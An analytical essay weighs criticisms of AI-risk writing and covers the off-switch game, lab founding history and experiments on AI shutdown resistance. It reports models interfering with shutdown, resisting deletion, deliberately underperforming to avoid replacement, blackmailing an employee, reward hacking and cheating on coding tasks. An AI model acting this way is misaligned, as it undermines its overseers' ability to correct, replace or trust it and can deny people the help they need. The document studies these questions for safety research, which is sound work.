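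Like Barnett and colleagues, Hashim wanted more evidence, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks a growing body of research shows many of the authors' concerns starting to come true, and he was frustrated that they used so little of it. A reader replied that 233 pages can't cover everything and that the online supplement includes more of the recent work.

Barnett and colleagues found six kinds of incident that Yudkowsky and Soares present as just what one would expect of AIs with alien drives. Among them are Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognizably human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay said it doesn't matter whether the drives are alien,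 because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. That seems right. The incidents are decent evidence that training can produce behaviour its designers don't want, and much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of why.

Telling parables may be a good tactic for readers new to the subject. The critics disagree about whether evidence supports the parables, which is a question of truth rather than tactics.

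### Little engagement with how current models are trained

In their second chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that engineers grow AIs rather than craft them. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can read the result as they would read ordinary code. They therefore expect AIs to have strange values that nobody chose. Collier points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would shift suddenly as it improved itself. If that is still his reason, his conclusion doesn't depend on how companies train today's models.

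If training does matter, she continues, some facts about it count against the thesis. Models learn from human writing, which carries human values. Companies have also made open hostility extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users when she wrote. She called the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because Soares and Yudkowsky use facts about current systems where these help and rely on pure reasoning where they don't. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they accept part of the description. They write that recent progress informs their views, but that neither ChatGPT nor any earlier language model prompted their worries.

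Other critics dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could shape human motives only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model, directly adjusts all of the model's parameters. Barnett and colleagues think this makes training more like upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. For example, someone raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run clever tests and make changes.

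Bensinger replies that the authors do discuss these differences, and that their argument doesn't depend on evolution. He argues that training that rewards success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives, which happen to combine to produce success under training conditions. He sees signs of this in today's models. Companies correct the bad behavior without fixing the drives that cause it, so a model that seems well behaved may misbehave as soon as a user switches to Portuguese. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, who called the usual method of correcting models with human feedback "a pile of crap".

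He also says the authors consider research on present systems insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident even of that, when researchers may soon have much more capable AIs to help them. This factual disagreement will probably take experiments to resolve.

The criticism is also tactical. Buck admired the authors' treatment of evolution, though he thought it left out several differences. But he doesn't love them as public representatives of AI safety, partly because they know little about experimental work on machine learning and "sometimes come across as blowhards to ML researchers". If he is right, the people best placed to check the argument are among the most likely to stop listening.

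### Claims that no observation could refute

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's insistence that it is friendly is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its makers trained it until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues think one could use this reasoning to dismiss any good behaviour. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. They consider a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" and closer to theology than to science if it makes predictions only about superintelligent AI and none that anyone can test on earlier systems.

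Barnett had made the same complaint in 2024, in a comment on the communications strategy of MIRI, where Soares is president. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of extinction this century above 80% unless the world paused AI, while Barnett put it below 20%. He argued that anyone whose model of the future justified such confidence should be able to predict something surprising that would happen before extinction. Yudkowsky's answer was that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them, which Barnett considered a cop-out.

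Another commenter observed that people can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Someone else replied that those forecasters nearly always have forecasts for 2040 and 2070 too, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will be in the meantime. A defender of Yudkowsky's answer brought up Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed that people would fly because birds do, long before anyone had a working design. That example is a good defence of the claim that superintelligence is possible, but a much weaker defence of a 99.5% forecast, which ought to come with some intermediate forecasts.

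A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' work replied more generally that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. The commenter added that when researchers produce dangerous behaviour in the laboratory, sceptics dismiss the set-up as a toy.

At least one step of the argument can be tested against evidence. The newsletter Changing Lanes objected in its *Book Review* that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. On reposting the review in 2026, its writer pointed to a new Anthropic report that might count against this objection. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgment would bring "punishment" on the transcript's author. About 74% of the judgments were positive. When models with no memory of that round were told that positive judgments would bring the punishment, the share of positive judgments dropped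 to 3%. The reviewer thought this might be the start of models wanting things. But wanting to spare someone punishment is rather human, which is closer to what Barnett and colleagues would predict than to what Yudkowsky and Soares would.

A claim that is hard to check can still be true, but its defenders can't easily justify being nearly certain of it. This criticism therefore rests in large part on their overconfidence.

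### Past predictions that failed

Yudkowsky and Soares write that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimized and ignored, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. In his Guardian article *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) replied that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, from Malthus's population apocalypse to the Y2K computer bug. He recalled that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts fear of AI in a long line of similar alarms, including overpopulation, and suggests that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply.

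Other failed predictions were about AI itself. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Collier thinks it has spent plenty of time in that range. Yudkowsky also doubted for years that neural networks would amount to much, though Collier notes that he has since admitted this was a mistake. In a 2022 post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel collected examples of what he saw as dramatic and overconfident forecasts. He labelled the examples cherry-picked, and later wrote that he should have either dropped his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

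Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares that he had not seen as far ahead as they had and should at least update his views. Alexander points out that alarms sometimes prove right. Early in 2020, when Covid was still mostly in China, the media called worries about a pandemic speculative. Shariatmadari grants that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

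Most readers of a popular book about superintelligence can't check its argument for themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the writer. The writer's failed forecasts are relevant to that decision, though they don't make the argument unsound.

### Saying it plainly

The purely tactical complaints are about tone and proposals. Hashim found Yudkowsky and Soares's prose smug and full of fantasy-novel flourishes that "do not project competence", which is a handicap for people asking for drastic measures. They want international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, with the bombing of data centres as a last resort. Hashim notes that military force implicitly backs every international agreement, so they could have said that instead of dwelling on the bombing.

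MIRI is blunt on purpose, for three reasons it gave in its 2024 strategy. Other organizations were already offering a moderate version of the message, often while agreeing with MIRI in private. Audiences were numb to ordinary political talk. And nothing milder would persuade governments to take a step as large as a worldwide halt. MIRI accepted that people might discount its staff or stop inviting them for a while, and it did not expect to win over most recognized AI experts. It was therefore willing to lose some standing among researchers. Critics object that other researchers may lose standing as well.

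When Alexander was handing out grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than groups with Harvard graduates or Hinton as a spokesperson. MIRI answered "moral clarity". He noticed that both camps sincerely hold their views and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations. Moderates want to keep the trust of academia, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious talk and might respond to someone unambiguous.

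Soares makes the fullest case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and it was then vetoed. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He thought it natural that national politicians were talking about AI rules as a gift to established companies or a handicap in the race with China, because drafters who really believed that everyone might die would have asked for more than annual reports. He concedes that he and his friend each took the same events as support for what they already believed, so those events can't show which of them was right.

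Soares's better evidence is the praise the book drew before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five gave strong endorsements, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time, which surprised even the friend. But Soares also reports that most people who work in AI, the field whose credibility is in question, declined to comment. He adds in a footnote that the courage he recommends is about content, and that arrogance can cause a backlash, so he and Hashim may disagree less about style than they first appear to.

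Defenders of plain speech also argue that people ignored the earlier, more careful warnings. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalls that more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, legislators drafted bills, and leading researchers toured the world to share their fears. Then the public started using AI to plan birthday parties and stopped discussing the end of the world. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because calling for a pause was not especially careful. If the public forgot that warning too, hedging may not be why people lost interest.

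Buck had worried that a book by Yudkowsky and Soares would take an opportunity away from a more reasonable author. He worried less after reading it, since he found it hard to imagine anyone writing a much better one, though he had not read *Uncontrollable*, Darren McKee's 2023 introduction to the same risks. A commenter on his post thought the book would instead help other authors. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had increased demand for such books, and a loud new one would bring publishers and interviewers to Yudkowsky and Soares's critics. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, already gives critics some of this attention. Its page *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists objections by MacAskill and by Barnett and colleagues alongside material by Yudkowsky and Soares.

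## The case that conceptual thinking and public argument are needed

Defenders of AI-risk writing agree with Ng that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If some failures appear only in systems more capable than today's, researchers who wait for data will learn about those failures only when they happen. Researchers also need ideas to know which data to collect. A model that behaves well because it shares its makers' goals would give the same results as one that behaves well because it has detected the test. Researchers would design an experiment to tell the two apart only after thinking that they might differ.

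That argument supports conceptual work, but defending the popular books also requires claiming that too few people would have done or funded this work if the worry had been discussed only in specialist papers.

### Engineering and philosophy

ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt described the disagreement in his 2022 essay series, *More Is Different for AI*. Researchers who take what he calls the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are small now but likely to grow. Those who take the philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and reason backward. They may use thought experiments about things no current system could do, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximizer.

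Engineers and philosophers sometimes agree for different reasons. Both think misaligned objectives are an important problem that will probably get worse, engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommender system and philosophers because of arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. They disagree more about robustness. Engineers worry about self-driving cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Philosophers tend to think more training data will fix this, and worry instead about tasks for which people could not supply the right data even in principle.

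Engineers can check their claims, but Steinhardt thinks they rely too much on current systems. ML systems have repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew, much as uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed together. GPT-3, for example, could translate from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had never explicitly trained it to learn that way. Anyone who extrapolates from past trends therefore has to account for more such surprises. Steinhardt expects future systems to fail in ways that no existing system does, and some of these failures may emerge too quickly for it to be safe to wait for them.

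Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, proposes using thought experiments alongside the two usual comparisons, with existing systems and with humans. But he thinks philosophers badly underrate data. His biggest disagreement with them is that he expects well-chosen experiments on current models to reveal a lot about later ones.

Steinhardt put the median ML researcher's sympathy for the philosophy approach at about 0%. One reason is that it sounds like science fiction, and committed engineers find it confused and ungrounded. Another is that engineering works so well for building AI. That success is weaker evidence that engineering works for predicting how AI will fail, which is a different task. Steinhardt guessed that ML researchers by default give empirical evidence 95% of the weight in their predictions. He recommended something nearer half, and estimated his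 own figure at 70%.

A reader objected that all of Steinhardt's examples of sudden change came from engineering, and asked for a case where philosophy had made better predictions. Steinhardt answered that he was not claiming philosophy was superior. The challenge was still fair, and self-preservation in AI systems is the best candidate for such a case.

### Self-preservation, from argument to experiment

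Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio address that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying on is a means to almost any goal, which gave a reason to doubt that turning such machines off would be easy. Bostrom brought this argument to a wide audience in *Superintelligence*. Others replied that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody programmed it to. Both sides argued informally, so it was hard to see what would settle the matter.

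In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues took a first step toward a formal treatment of shutdown. They looked for a way to adjust a machine's goal so that it would accept being shut down but otherwise behave as before. Their best result was a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who included Russell, changed the set-up. Their robot wants whatever is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to her, and *U* may be negative. The robot can act at once, bypassing her. It can propose the action and wait, which leaves her free to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The incentive to leave the switch alone is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

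Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E is the expected value, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows the action when it is worth *U* to her. If Δ is positive, the robot does best by waiting.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The table compares this robot with one that is certain the action is worth 10.

| Robot's choice | Unsure robot, human never errs | Certain robot, human never errs | Certain robot, human errs one time in ten |
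|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Propose and wait | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Δ | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The unsure robot gains by waiting because the human will stop the action exactly when it would harm her. The robot would still wait if she chose wrongly up to 40% of the time. The certain robot learns nothing from her decision, so it has a reason to disable the switch if she might make a mistake. Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for machines that are sure of their goal and deal with fallible people, but it can fail for machines that are unsure. This is the mathematics behind Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible*.

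Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't make a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless. The game has only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what the human wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, because the original assumptions about both were typically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved again that an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human values.

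Companies don't build language models like the robot in this game, so tests on them can't confirm the theorem, but they can show whether the behaviour that worried Omohundro occurs. The first such tests were questionnaires. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). In 2025 the research group Palisade set models simple maths problems, with a shutdown mechanism that would stop them before they finished. Some models interfered with the mechanism. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports rates as high as 97% when models were explicitly told not to interfere. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this. Clearer instructions reduced the interference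 in most models but didn't end it.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed the test in *Instrumental Choices* to reduce that ambiguity. They wrote seven realistic computer tasks, such as completing an analysis before the machine running it is decommissioned. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut, which usually broke the rules and involved avoiding shutdown, taking resources or something similar. They made eight versions of each task to isolate the effects of particular conditions, and ran ten models three times on each version, for a total of 1,680 runs.

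The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, about 5%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the approved method was blocked, the count rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling models that the task was critical made no difference. The comparison closest to Omohundro's argument used versions that allowed the shortcut, and models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it served no purpose. Usefulness therefore seems to matter, as the theory predicts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that such behaviour does not by itself confirm instrumental convergence, since their test records what models do, not what goals they have.

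*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger test, specifically of self-preservation. A simulated person brings an AI agent a problem. The agent discovers that solving it means accepting its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, or a similar loss, and the person leaves the decision to the agent. Zhang and colleagues counted any behaviour that prevented, delayed or reversed the change as self-preservation, whatever the reason. They found it in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models and 142 scenarios, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the person did not get what they needed. Self-preservation blocked the outcome the person needed in 24% of episodes when the agent faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when it faced restriction.

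They also built pairs of scenarios with the same decision but different consequences. Agents deliberately underperformed on a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. In another pair, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when its memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes.

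Agents that gave a reason for resisting most often cited what would happen to them (37% of self-preservation cases), followed by the task (30%) and the effect on other people (19%). These may not be their real reasons. If they are, the cases that cite the task best fit Omohundro's argument, which was about machines that stay on to achieve some other goal. An agent that objects to its own deletion might just be reproducing what people write about death.

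The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the support from two earlier studies as weakly positive. It concluded that nobody could yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to how researchers built the scenarios. The pairs in *SurvAIval* help distinguish the two, but they are still constructed scenarios.

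Omohundro's philosophical argument predicted the behavior that Palisade tested for 17 years later, and explained why to expect it. But only experiments could show how often models would do this and why one would do it 16 times as often as another.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Steinhardt had already tried to combine the two approaches in 2016, when he was at Stanford. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a group that included him, listed five problems that researchers could start work on at once. They wrote about accidents, meaning harm that a system causes because its designers chose the wrong objective or were careless about how it learns. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office:

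| Problem | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it stops looking |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because people can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
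| Distributional shift | It takes habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor |

The paperclip maximizer is an extreme version of the robot with the vase, since in both the designer specified one thing and left out everything else that matters. The vase problem is easier to study. Amodei and colleagues proposed having a simulated agent push a block through a room of obstacles, with a new layout every time, to see whether it could learn to avoid them without being told to. For scalable oversight, they suggested training an agent to play Atari games when it received its true score only occasionally. They also wanted a speech recognizer that could detect when noise or an unfamiliar accent was making it unreliable.

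"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that public discussion of AI risk had focused on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with the wrong goals. It said that people could discuss accidents without these scenarios, and that using them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It proposed starting instead from practical issues with modern methods.

Critics can fairly cite that passage, but some of the paper's concepts came from people who speculated. Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a generalization of "wireheading", the older worry that a machine might seize control of its own reward signal. They credit an informal 2012 discussion of "low impact" agents by Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, with a version of the side-effects problem. They also say that MIRI had studied several of the issues "at a more philosophical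 level", and that informal posts by Steinhardt and his co-author Paul Christiano inspired parts of the paper.

ML researchers had done a good deal of work on safe exploration and distributional shift, but less on side effects and reward hacking, which owed more to the speculative writers. This is decent evidence that the writers noticed something the field had missed, and that engineers were needed to make their ideas usable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and found aspects that the engineers' framework did not cover.

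### Were the experiments built to confirm the idea?

A concept that tells researchers what to look for may also lead them to see it when it isn't there. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made this objection to research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. All twelve worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they wrote that they took the risks seriously.

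"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who lived with the animals collected such moments and thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it, and that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his findings.

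Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in work on scheming:

- Researchers relied on anecdotes. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- Many studies had no proper control condition. One study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, though they might just have been bad moves.
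- The theory was unclear. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and also to shut down, it may waver between the two. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that an existential risk.
- Researchers described models as "pretending" or "willing" when the results didn't justify those words.

They also noted that a small, close-knit group had written most of the papers, and that many in it already believed very powerful AI was near. In the best-known experiment, in which a model blackmailed an employee, the researchers had ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of cases when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test.

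Much of this criticism was right about the research of 2025. But it does not count against conceptual work in general, because the critics of theory are asking for more careful concepts. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to define what would count as scheming before they test for it. They also grant that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI is quickly becoming more capable and chimpanzees were not.

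The 2026 experiments answer some of the objections. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included a version in which the shortcut was useless, the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues wanted. Zhang and colleagues checked an automated judge against human ratings and used fixed rules to decide whether the necessary step had happened. Telling agents they were being evaluated lowered self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

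The objection still applies to the headline rate of 26.4% in *SurvAIval*. The basic scenarios combine eight pressures that Zhang and colleagues thought might encourage self-preservation, so the rate is not an estimate of how often agents resist in ordinary use. *Instrumental Choices* uses more ordinary tasks and may come closer to such an estimate, but it measures a different range of behaviour, and its designers also warn against reading its rate as a real-world risk.

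### Papers or books?

None of these concepts had to be published in a bestseller. Omohundro wrote a conference paper, and Bostrom first published his version of instrumental convergence in an academic journal. Critics can therefore accept everything above about conceptual work and still think the field would have done as well without the books.

Public argument helped set the question for at least one of the papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the off-switch game as a way to examine informal arguments in a recent debate. They cite a public panel discussion, a press interview with Facebook's AI expert and an article by Russell in *Scientific American*.

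The books may have helped more through funding. The Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's $10 million, helped fund the off-switch game, and one of its 2015 grants supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*. A popular book could plausibly lead to useful research this way. But this research might have happened anyway, since Google and OpenAI employed several of the people who worked on *Concrete Problems*, and Russell was already an established professor.

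### Concepts that did not pay off

Counting only successful ideas would again be survivorship bias. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine of them thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly Yudkowsky's early blog posts and *Superintelligence*. The sample was not representative. Everyone in it took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, which makes the criticism more striking, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer.

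Two of the researchers pointed to MIRI's work on idealized agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner that no real computer could run. Today's most capable systems look little like it. Jamie Bernardi made a similar point, saying that the older picture was of an AI that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles, but that in practice AI's power has come from huge amounts of training data. He added that if an AI seeks power, it may have learned to do so from humans rather than through instrumental convergence. That explanation would fit the agents in *SurvAIval* that cited their own fate.

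Bostrom warned against using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does well, to align a very advanced AI. He argued that such a system would learn to maximize the reward itself and end up wireheading. Alex Turner called it a mistake to treat this outcome as inherent to the method, though some systems might turn out that way. But Turner has also done theoretical work. In 2021 he and his colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, avoiding shutdown is on average the best policy for most reward functions.

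Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought that past theory-only projects "did not work that well" and expected the same of current ones. Evan Hubinger defended the early work, saying that theory was the best anyone could do when there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. That explains why people worked on theory, but it doesn't make the results more useful. Hubinger also told McLean that the best work to do now "is all empirical". Adam Gleave, too, wanted more evidence and less abstract argument, but he warned that the field could go too far in that direction.

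## The case that the warnings helped bring about what they warn of

Critics charge that AI-risk writing and the community around it inspired enough ambitious readers to start, fund and staff the companies now racing toward superintelligence. Readers of a book about a machine powerful enough to end humanity also learn that somebody may soon be able to build one. Some will conclude that nobody should, but others will want to build it first or make sure that someone careful does.

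People who agree on little else argue that the warnings helped bring about what they warn of. Shakeel Hashim, who takes the danger seriously, wrote in *Book Review* that the warnings proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". *Nature*'s editorial applied a version of this argument to governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the point more cheerfully in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

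### Readers who became founders

Altman supported this claim in the same post by saying that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the field in general AI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable discussed the subject, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman benefits if one of his fiercest critics shares the responsibility, so his word alone is weak evidence, but earlier events support much of what he wrote.

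Yudkowsky's most direct help to DeepMind was introducing two of its three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Legg had long admired Yudkowsky's work, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". But the founders started DeepMind in 2010, four years before *Superintelligence*, so none of the bestsellers could have inspired it.

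OpenAI fits the charge better. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The following February, Sam Altman praised the book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. (The email came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.) Musk and Altman launched OpenAI that December with several others, including Greg Brockman, who had read Yudkowsky avidly when he was young. Musk had given his $10 million for safety research earlier the same year.

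Bostrom's account of explosive growth made it seem enormously important who developed the technology first. Altman supplied the premise that nobody could stop it. Anyone who accepts both ideas has a reason to race, although Bostrom's book did not advise anyone to start another lab.

Anthropic began in a similar way. Seven OpenAI employees left and founded it in 2021, led by Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do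 the most good and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

People who distrusted the leading lab have twice responded by starting a competitor. Anthropic now employs more than 5,000 people, and in the prospectus for its stock market debut in November 2026, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Would the labs have existed anyway?

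Many of the people who made deep learning work paid no attention to the warnings. Yoshua Bengio has written that for a long time he minimized colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. Andrew Ng helped start Google's deep learning group in 2011, and Yann LeCun set up Facebook's AI lab in 2013. Neither needed Bostrom's writing to convince him that AI was worth building. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Companies with that much money and talent would very probably have built powerful AI without Yudkowsky's writing.

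They might have done it later, though. Google had capable chatbots before ChatGPT but was slow to release them, and the rush began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI had got that far by betting on ever larger models, and Dario Amodei, one of the people there most worried about safety, led much of that work. The writing most likely brought the race forward and changed who was leading it. Any estimate of how many years sooner the race began is guesswork.

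Some safety research exists because worried people joined the labs, which counts against this case, but the best-known example is awkward for both sides. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Paul Christiano, Amodei and Legg taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two video clips looked better. They wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody can write down. OpenAI later used the same method, training on human feedback, to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The method made models better behaved and also much easier to sell.

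Other work is easier to count as a gain for safety. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. That assessment was one of the ways the company found the blackmail and similar behaviour. Outsiders could not have assessed the models during training without Anthropic's cooperation, but they can do a good deal once a model is public. Palisade, for example, ran its shutdown tests from outside the labs. So only part of the safety research done by lab staff depends on their working at a lab.

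### Whether to work at a frontier lab

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (October 2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He granted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He had just briefed the UN Security Council, where Altman and Dario Amodei gave similar speeches. Altman told the Council that "we have a choice in front of us", and Bengio replied that the heads of the labs were not acting as if they believed it.

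Each company says it must get there before its rivals, and America must get there before China. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build AI safely. He offers his own non-profit, LawZero, as an alternative. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month, a large sum for a non-profit but tiny compared with Anthropic's value.

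Safety researchers have moved both into and out of AI companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was leaving a major funder of safety research to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Ten months later, Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described his move to METR, an independent organization that evaluates how safe AI systems are. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company, not just Anthropic, to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Jacob Coxon's resignation that week had prompted him to speak sooner than he had planned.

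Anthropic came under much sharper attack on November 18, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Altman and Amodei had signed, organized a new one. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers also said the company had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

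The signatories include Nate Soares, who is known for his warnings about AI; Thomas Dietterich and Gary Marcus, who have both criticized those warnings; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can hardly all object to Anthropic for the same reason. But the accusation about branding resembles the charge against the founders, since it holds that fear of AI has become a way to attract people and money to build it.

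Responding to such criticism in general, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially and by making safety something companies compete on. There is some evidence for this. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to how capable its models were, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. But Anthropic has since loosened its policy and given up its promise to stop even if other companies did not, so the example it can set is now less demanding.

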